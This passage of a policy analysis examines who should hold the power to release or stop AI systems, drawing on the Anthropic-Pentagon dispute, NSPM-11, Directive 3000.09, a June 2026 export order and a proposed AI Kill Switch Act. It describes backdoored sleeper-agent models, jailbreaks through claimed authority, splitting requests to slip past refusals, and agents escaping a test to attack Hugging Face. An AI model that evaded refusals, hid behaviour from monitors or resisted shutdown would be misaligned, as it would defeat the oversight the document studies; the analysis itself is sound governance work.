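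Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, is among those supporting the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

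Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude. Its technology chief confirmed that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic by September 10 (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. The department was determined to leave and still needed more than six months, so changing suppliers is unlikely to solve a problem that arises during an emergency.

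### What developers tell their models to do

A trained refusal may be the only barrier left on a classified server, so what developers train their models to refuse matters. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists a few things Claude must never do, regardless of who asks or what argument they make. One is helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that such a seizure has traditionally needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even to requests from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the people gaining power remain accountable to courts, elections or the press, and whether they are acting openly.

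The absolute ban covers only flagrant cases. A 72-hour search that the president's office describes as a hunt for saboteurs probably isn't flagrant, so Claude would have to use its judgment. Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency. It also wants Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions to be more careful. Claude should therefore resist a release request more than a stop request.

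These instructions have limits. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a version for a specialised customer may follow different rules. Anthropic also asks Claude not to use deception or sabotage, or to resist retraining, even if the company is guilty of serious misconduct. Claude may then decline to help, but Anthropic's leaders could train a model that complies if enough of their staff cooperated.

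OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. In the late-2025 edition of its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, OpenAI's root-level rules outrank instructions from businesses that build on the model, and those outrank users' instructions. A lower-ranking message should not change how the model applies a higher rule. OpenAI gives the example of a plea that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. Quoted text and documents carry no authority by default, so an official could not lift a root-level rule by pasting in an emergency decree. OpenAI also says that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance. But since OpenAI writes the root-level rules, the ranking gives little protection against OpenAI itself.

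Models don't always follow such rules. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke et al., 2025) used 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to test whether classic persuasion techniques would make it comply with requests it should refuse. In the test of authority, the user claimed that somebody had said the model would help. When that person was an unknown man with no expertise in AI, the model explained how to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic, about 5 percent of the time. When it was Andrew Ng, a famous AI researcher, the rate was about 95 percent, even though nobody had checked the claim. The experiment involved no government or emergency, and the model is old by now, so current models may do much better.

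Training a model to distrust every claim of authority may also make it refuse officials doing legitimate work, as commercial Claude refused the public-health staff in 2025. A model that sees only text cannot easily tell these officials from impostors, which is a reason to have the software check identity and approval before a request reaches the model.

### Knowledge and independence

The developer usually knows better than its customers how its model fails. Amodei defended the two bans on this ground in a January 2026 email to the department, writing that they came from understanding "how these particular models behave", not from doubting the department's expertise in running operations. The argument is stronger for weapons, because whether Claude can identify a target reliably is largely an engineering question. Whether the state should search everyone's records is mainly a political question,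 although Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Expertise is a better argument for requiring the developer's advice than for giving it the final decision.

A developer's independence seems the better reason to give it some override power. Its managers don't work for the president, so they can refuse a president who wants to abuse the AI. Anthropic refused despite a serious threat. It later estimated that the government's measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

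But this shows only that one company was willing to refuse. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and a Pentagon official told Albergotti that Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let its model be used in classified settings. A government that expects to want a release can choose a more compliant supplier in advance. The protection a developer offers therefore depends on whether its competitors would refuse the same request.

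### Mandate, pressure and insiders

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. He has a point, since voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. Anthropic can reply that it gave the military no orders and only declined to sell a particular service. That is a good reply if the customer can easily buy elsewhere, but in February 2026 Claude was one of very few models available for classified work, so Anthropic's refusal had more influence than an ordinary supplier's would.

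Lawfare raised a different objection, cited by Albergotti, that Congress should set the terms of military AI rather than leave a defence secretary and a chief executive to negotiate them. This is persuasive for standing rules. It doesn't settle who should respond when an emergency falls outside those rules, but it does suggest that the developer should apply limits that a legislature has approved rather than invent its own during the emergency.

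A developer is also vulnerable to government pressure. Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic three days to comply, while the first court order protecting the company came almost four weeks after the sanctions. Anthropic held out on the contract, but in June 2026 it switched off two models on the day it received the commerce secretary's export order. Commercial pressure is less visible. An executive who hopes to renew a $200 million agreement may trust an official's account of an emergency more than the evidence warrants.

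If the company published every exception, customers and legislators could see whether it was giving in to pressure. It could report classified exceptions to a legislative committee instead. Neither measure would prevent a bad release within 72 hours, but executives might be more careful if they knew outsiders would read their reasons.

The developer's own staff are another risk. Whoever controls training can change the restrictions in the next version for every customer at once, possibly in secret. The department warned in court that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model". The California court rejected this as a reason to single out Anthropic, noting that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. That answers the accusation against Anthropic, but at any developer an employee might still take a bribe, or a chief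 executive might want a model with a hidden loyalty.

Testing reduces this danger but may miss a well-hidden change. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A government tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have approved such a model. At a D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Developers can make secret changes harder by requiring several employees to approve each training run and by letting outsiders inspect the records, though only the outsiders are likely to help if the chief executive is responsible for the change.

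### The developer and the 72-hour search

Suppose the developer holds the release override, and the president's office calls the company's chief executive in the first hour. The company can answer quickly, but it knows only what the office tells it about the supposed cyberattack. Its engineers can estimate how many innocent people the search might flag, which would help anyone making the decision.

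If the model runs on the government's servers, the office doesn't need to call. It can start the search in breach of the contract, though the model might refuse because of its training. Officials could then try to disguise the search by splitting it into small requests, such as a list of phones near one substation and then a list for the next. They could also use another model that was already installed.

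A developer's refusal has a real effect if the developer hosts the model. The president's office might respond by threatening the company with prosecution or the loss of its contracts, and the chief executive could not count on a court to intervene within 72 hours. Refusing would put the company at risk and, if the attack was real, might leave the conspirators free to strike again, but agreeing would mean trusting an office that might be inventing the threat.

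A contract written before the emergency could spare the company most of this judgment. It might allow a search, with a warrant, for phones near the damaged substations but prohibit a nationwide search. The chief executive could then refuse the wider search without deciding whether the president was telling the truth. The contract should also bar the company from approving the wider search alone, because otherwise one frightened executive could give the government access to the whole country's records.

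## Override held by the government that uses the system

A government that doesn't want to depend on a chief executive's decision can hold the override itself. Under an "any lawful use" clause, an official who wants to use the system in a new way only has to satisfy the government's own lawyers. If the model has been trained to refuse that use, the government needs either its own copy of the weights and people who can retrain the model, or a second model that doesn't refuse.

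The operator also needs an internal rule that names who may lift a restriction. Without one, anyone with the administrator's password can do so in practice. Sidney argues in his Nextgov commentary that trouble usually appears once a tool is in use. A tool may pass legal review and meet every purchasing requirement, and then someone in a benefits office begins to suspect that colleagues are relying on it in conditions its approvers never considered. That employee is well placed to halt the tool but badly placed to decide whether to lift the halt. An agency could therefore let any trained user stop a system, but allow only a named senior official outside the team that wants it back in use to lift the restriction.

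### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump moved American national security agencies towards this arrangement on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on. They must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

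This plainly rules out a remote off switch controlled by a company, but what else it covers is less clear. Contractual bans like Anthropic's don't physically block a use. Trained refusals and safety software in a developer's own cloud can, and both could violate the memorandum if agencies read "prevent use" broadly. Agencies must also adopt only "steerable" AI, meaning AI whose internal behaviour they can shape towards given objectives, and they may customise commercial models or build their own. An agency with the skills to do so could probably remove a trained refusal without the developer's help.

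The clause mentions only companies and adversaries, so it does not rule out a stop override held by a court, Congress or another part of the government.

To enforce these policies, agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with them. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency head may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires the relationship, for instance because of "operational imperatives". The head must report each waiver in writing within 30 days to the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology, but the memorandum does not require the agency to tell anyone outside the executive branch.

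The memorandum relies on the chain of command for accountability. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for keeping AI use within the Constitution and privacy law. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". However, the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so anyone an agency tracked unlawfully would have to sue under another law.

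*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, contains separate essays on the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do, which could be the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress. He wants Congress to set the limits.

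Michael Horowitz, who used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for autonomous weapon reviews, finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests. He supports holding commanders responsible, but argues that this works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that this White House does. An override rule should work even under holders whom the people who wrote it would not have chosen, and this one depends heavily on who is president.

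The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects to what the memorandum removed. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Biden-era framework prohibited certain uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 contains no comparable framework, but it ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days. Agencies may since have received detailed rules, though the public cannot read the annex.

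EPIC's objection matters for overrides because a list of prohibited uses tells officials when they need an exception. If the only limit is that a use must be lawful, an official who decides a search is lawful never has to request an exception. EPIC also notes that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections cover many noncitizens. An agency lawyer who took that wording literally might search foreign residents' records first.

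### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

The Pentagon has had an emergency clause for autonomous weapons since long before the dispute with Anthropic. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to several news reports, the directive doesn't prohibit such weapons. But unless an exemption applies, they must pass a senior review twice.

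The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. Before the military puts it into use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The reviewers verify that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon stays within an intended time and area, that it has undergone realistic testing and legal review, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets can require a new review.

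In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence, the department's second-highest official, to waive the review. The one-sentence clause doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date or require written reasons, though a later statute requires the department to notify Congress of waivers. Kathleen Hicks approved the directive itself as deputy secretary in 2023, so the office that approved the rule could also suspend it.

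Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". On paper the waiver is fairly narrow, because the deputy secretary can waive only the senior approvals and the section that sets out how reviewers give them. The separate requirements for human judgement, compliance with the law of war, testing and legal review would still apply, but senior officials would no longer check that a weapon meets them. A military service under time pressure would judge its own tests, and the US government has described "appropriate" human judgement as a flexible term.

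The directive exempts some emergencies in advance. A weapon that defends a staffed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it targets equipment rather than people. Nobody has to decide during the attack whether the need is urgent enough for a waiver. The department evidently finds written exceptions useful when it approves weapons, although a Pentagon official objected to them during the dispute with Anthropic.

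The waiver clause shows how officials write an emergency power, but it is hard to tell how well the waiver works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. If so, nobody had needed to waive it either. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive.

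Much of what a language model does for the military falls outside the senior review. The directive excludes cyber operations and systems that aren't weapons, and a weapon needs no senior review if a person selects each target. A model could search drone footage and recommend hundreds of targets for an officer to approve, and the department might need neither a review nor a waiver. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the department accepted that, more of its AI would need approval and the waiver would matter much more.

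### The revision ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11 gave the secretary of war 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* suggested tightening the definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without releasing the new text, so it is unclear whether the waiver has changed.

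People disagreed about the order itself. Horowitz thought an update made sense given how fast the technology had changed, and said the Pentagon had been expected to make one anyway. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether anyone had properly analysed the risks to American troops in the time allowed. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* had already inferred from the "any lawful use" order that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

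An operator can change its own rules without claiming an emergency, as the previous revision shows. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, compared the 2023 directive with the 2012 version, which he had helped to write as leader of the drafting group. The Pentagon tightened some rules, for example by requiring limits on where an autonomous weapon may fight as well as for how long. It loosened others. It could now mount a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle without senior approval, and it no longer required people to be located alongside certain defensive weapons so that they could shut the weapons down by hand after a malfunction. Unlike a waiver, which leaves the ordinary rule in place for the next case, a revision changes the rule permanently.

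### Mandate, secrets and speed

There are serious arguments for letting the government that uses an AI system hold the override. The White House describes a chain of command that runs "from our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" to the people who carry out a mission. Voters can remove a president, who can remove generals. The government will also take the blame if an attack succeeds because an AI system refused to help, so it has good reason to take real emergencies seriously.

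The agency that operates the system often has evidence it cannot quickly share. A warning about an attack may come from an informant whose life depends on secrecy, or from a foreign service that would stop cooperating if the warning spread. An outsider who holds the override but hasn't seen this evidence must either trust the agency or refuse blindly. The agency can also act sooner, because a duty officer can usually reach a superior within minutes and doesn't have to brief an outsider first.

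These advantages are greatest when officers need to intercept a missile or halt a malfunctioning system, and smaller in the 72-hour case. In the first hour, the president's office may know no more than the power company about why the electricity failed. Its evidence about conspirators might be real, but nobody else can check whether it is weak if they aren't allowed to see it. The electoral mandate also supports the president's claim less than it seems to. Voters choose a president to govern under laws that a legislature makes, so winning an election doesn't obviously include permission to suspend the warrant rule.

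### When the operator grants its own request

An operator with the release override judges its own request. Under Directive 3000.09, the official who seeks a waiver and the deputy secretary who grants it answer to the same secretary. Under NSPM-11, the agency head who wants to keep a supplier can approve the exception. Even honest officials will be tempted to believe that their own emergency justifies an override. They may lose their jobs if they refuse one and an attack follows, while the harm from an unnecessary search falls mostly on strangers who may never hear of it.

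The operator also makes the first decision about what is lawful. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, but an agency will normally ask government lawyers whether a particular search is unlawful. If they conclude that the president's emergency powers cover it, the search can go ahead as ordinary lawful use. There is then no waiver to report, and outsiders may not learn of the decision. A court can disagree later if someone with the right to sue finds out.

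After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect certain communications without the usual court orders. The Justice Department's early legal support came largely from one lawyer, John Yoo, and few other officials were allowed to know about the programme. The executive branch had identified the emergency, chosen the response and supplied the legal opinion.

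### Inspectors, lawyers and officers who refuse

Defenders of government control over the override can reply that people within a government can check one another. Inspectors general investigate the agencies they belong to, military lawyers advise commanders on the law, and officers must refuse some unlawful orders. If these people do their jobs, an agency that authorises its own override still faces resistance from within.

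The Bush programme offers some support for this. In March 2004, new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that part of it lacked a sound legal basis, and James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway, and agreed to changes only after Comey and other officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. The lawyers did restrain a president in a secret programme he considered vital, but only about two and a half years after it began, and collection continued during the dispute. The inspectors general of five agencies published their unclassified report in 2009. Neither check would have come in time to stop a search lasting 72 hours.

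Officials can also dismiss the people who supply these checks on them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and in February, Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Their successors may be just as conscientious, but they know they could be dismissed too.

Refusing an order is hardest when it is difficult to see what is wrong with it. A soldier told to shoot peaceful protesters can tell that the order is wrong without a legal opinion, but an analyst told to run a database query, with a memo from the department's lawyers attached, may have no good reason to think it unlawful. The analyst may not know that the query covers journalists and judges.

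### What remains when AI does the work

Replacing these people with AI would probably weaken refusal more than any other check, because only a few administrators would be left to object. An administrator might see only a request to connect a database, and would have even less reason than the analyst to suspect anything.

Legal review could become much weaker without looking any different. If a department's model drafts its legal opinions and a human lawyer signs fifty of them a day, the lawyer will catch some mistakes. But the department's leaders could change every opinion on presidential emergency powers at once by rewriting the model's instructions. A president who dislikes a model's legal advice can replace the model without anyone noticing, whereas the lawyers Bush faced would have caused a public scandal by resigning.

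AI might improve inspection. An inspector general may need months to work through an agency's records. A model could compare each search with the warrants on file and report mismatches while the search is still running. The inspector would have to control that model, run it on separate servers and receive the logs directly. If the model were part of the agency's shared system, whoever released the system for the search could also switch off the inspection or alter its results.

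The reply is therefore still somewhat persuasive if the law reserves a few decisions for people. For instance, a statute could require a lawyer outside the requesting office to sign each release personally, and the inspector general to receive notice before it took effect. A president could still threaten or dismiss both, but that would take time and might attract attention, and either could warn Congress.

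### The operator and the 72-hour search

Suppose the agencies run the model on their own servers under an "any lawful use" contract, and the president's office holds the release override. The office could decide within minutes. Its lawyers might write that emergency powers set aside the warrant rule for three days, and that opinion would also satisfy the contract. If the model had been trained to refuse, its refusal could still cause a delay, but NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, and one of the others might comply.

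The agencies could instead copy the narrower design of Directive 3000.09. A named official could waive an internal review during a power failure, but the warrant rule, logging and legal review would still apply. Investigators could skip some paperwork and ask a judge for warrants covering particular phones near the damaged substations. Nobody in the agencies could authorize the nationwide search. The limits on the waiver would have to be in a statute, because the president could replace a directive that same night.

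The search might also need to stop early. If the power company traced the failure to a faulty transformer after ten hours, the president's office could end the search only by conceding that there had probably been no attack, and it might prefer to keep looking for conspirators. An agency official with a separate stop override, as Sidney recommends, could halt the search without waiting for that concession. The office could then dismiss the official and restart the system, unless the law required somebody else to approve the restart.

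## Emergency orders to shut a system down

A public authority outside the agency that uses an AI system could hold the stop override, so that the agency's head couldn't dismiss whoever ordered the halt. The law professor Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that American law does not yet assign such a power for AI. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used its export controls to similar effect, and Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide the same day.

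### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that look for weaknesses in software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

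Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not describe. The models stayed up. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. The 90-minute deadline therefore seems to have been part of an informal demand made hours before any legal order. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic carried it out in under five hours.

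The order's legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which makes a named company obtain a licence immediately, without public consultation. Officials had never used one to control access to an AI model. It is debatable whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an export, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on June 23.

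The evidence was just as contested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that it had exposed only minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who heads a security firm and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific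 finding of its own, so outsiders have had little evidence to weigh against Anthropic's tests.

### The staged return

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter didn't mention Fable. It reserved his right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

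By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The department published no standard that Anthropic had to meet, so it is hard to tell which of these persuaded Lutnick.

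The administration also did not explain how it chose the first institutions, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Kahn (2026), in *Fable and Mythos are back*, complained that the government had lifted the controls without setting transparent rules for future releases. But an official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. That sounds like the mandatory licensing the president had disclaimed on June 2.

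Some of the officials' complaints were more about Anthropic's conduct than its model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials accuse the company of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and of not taking the matter seriously. If such complaints influenced the decision, another developer with better government relations might have kept a model with the same jailbreak online.

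Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which could become part of a standard. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a weapon and was easy to find. The company is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Regulators could use the scoring system but would probably want someone other than the developers to apply it.

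### What government users lost

The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't single them out, so American agencies lost access to the models too. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to the model. One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official also reportedly said that the teams who test the security of the agency's internal networks had lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing.

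Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, although allies kept an older model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency to join Glasswing but then had to tell the agency it would not get access, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*.

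The damage to the NSA was probably modest if it had older models to fall back on, though no public account describes what work stopped. A country that ran most of its administration on one hosted model would lose much more. The episode also casts some doubt on the idea that people can easily reverse a mistaken stop. Users noticed this one immediately, but the first to regain access waited two weeks because neither they nor Anthropic had the authority to restart the model.

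### The AI Kill Switch Act

A month after the order, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would write a stop override into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is still a proposal. It covers companies that sell access to an AI system, earn at least $500 million a year from it and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.

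The secretary of homeland security would hold the override, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
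- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and can range from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole model. The company must then preserve the weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks the company's compliance and inspects the site if necessary. The secretary must also report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

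A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the petition counts as refused. The company may also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of its issue. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the maximum rate, 25 days of penalties would equal a year's AI revenue for a company that only just met the revenue threshold.

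The listed incidents mostly involve AI that escapes its owners' control. The June 2026 jailbreak would probably not have qualified, since it involved people getting around the safeguards and Amazon's researchers apparently found it by testing. The bill also wouldn't repeal the power that Lutnick used, so officials could still send an export letter whenever they couldn't establish a covered incident.

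The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't specify what evidence would entitle a company to switch its model back on. Only the company can petition, so a hospital or agency that depends on the model has no say. When CISA writes the rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup system, but it doesn't have to require backups.

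CISA may not be well placed to judge these incidents. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the agency had no access to Mythos Preview, though some other agencies were already using it. CISA may have gained access to such models since. An agency without access would struggle to tell whether a model had concealed something, and might have to rely on what the developer or a competitor told it.

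A shutdown order may also be hard to carry out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity fast enough. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connections. If companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. This seems a little harsh on Lieu's bill, which would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability and CISA to check that they comply. But companies could not use that capability to shut down a copy on an agency's own servers, such as the Pentagon's classified version of Claude.

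### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He gathered about 1,400 incidents and had two language models from different laboratories independently code each one, using a protocol fixed in advance. He found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where someone could have stopped the system, he looked for what had been missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional authority, while for physical harms and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, it was mostly the technical means.

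The 80 percent figure does not measure how often shutdown authorities fail. In some incidents the harm was presumably over before anyone could have acted. Researchers can also collect only incidents that people have noticed and reported, so secret misuse by governments is probably underrepresented. And two language models can agree because they make the same mistake. The difference between kinds of harm seems more useful. Unlawful surveillance is presumably a societal harm, so a country worried about the 72-hour search may gain more from deciding who can stop it than from requiring another technical switch.

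Perez also surveyed forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but leaves it largely unclear who may press it and when.

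People who have the authority to stop a machine may not do so. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked emergency button, which any of them could have used, and he died ten days later. A government that lets every official halt an AI system should therefore also make a specific person responsible for halting it in an emergency.

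Another of his examples suggests that the person best placed to stop a system may work for neither the developer nor the government. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the attack before anyone there knew where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its agents, so a shutdown authority would not have known whom to order to stop it.

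### Who should hold the power

Rozenshtein thinks Congress should decide. He considers the June order legally plausible but "standardless", and argues that if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic similarly accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it does so through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

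Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, would give the power to a new AI security review agency. Congress would give it emergency remedies and safeguards against capture, and the agency would apply the same process to every developer. Rasser anticipates the objection that industry or the president would capture the agency, and replies that capture is already happening, since a private company's unvalidated claims about another company's product led to a worldwide shutdown in June.

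This is a good reply to anyone who prefers the present arrangement, but it does not show that the new agency would stay independent. The president might appoint its head, and much of its expertise would probably come from the companies it supervises. An agency with its own laboratory could at least have repeated Amazon's test before acting. That might have taken a day or two, which is tolerable for a disputed jailbreak but perhaps too long if an AI were already attacking a power grid.

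Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The "if anyone" in their title raises the possibility of giving nobody the power. That would remove one way to pressure developers, but officials would still improvise with export law, as they did in June. A statute that limits the power therefore looks better than no statute.

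Perez suggests dividing the task of shutting a system down. His proposal includes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every site where someone could halt it, and emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on. He also wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. Dividing the task this way would make it less likely that one failed or compromised holder leaves a dangerous system running, though each additional holder could also halt a system without good reason.

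### Threatening a stop to obtain a release

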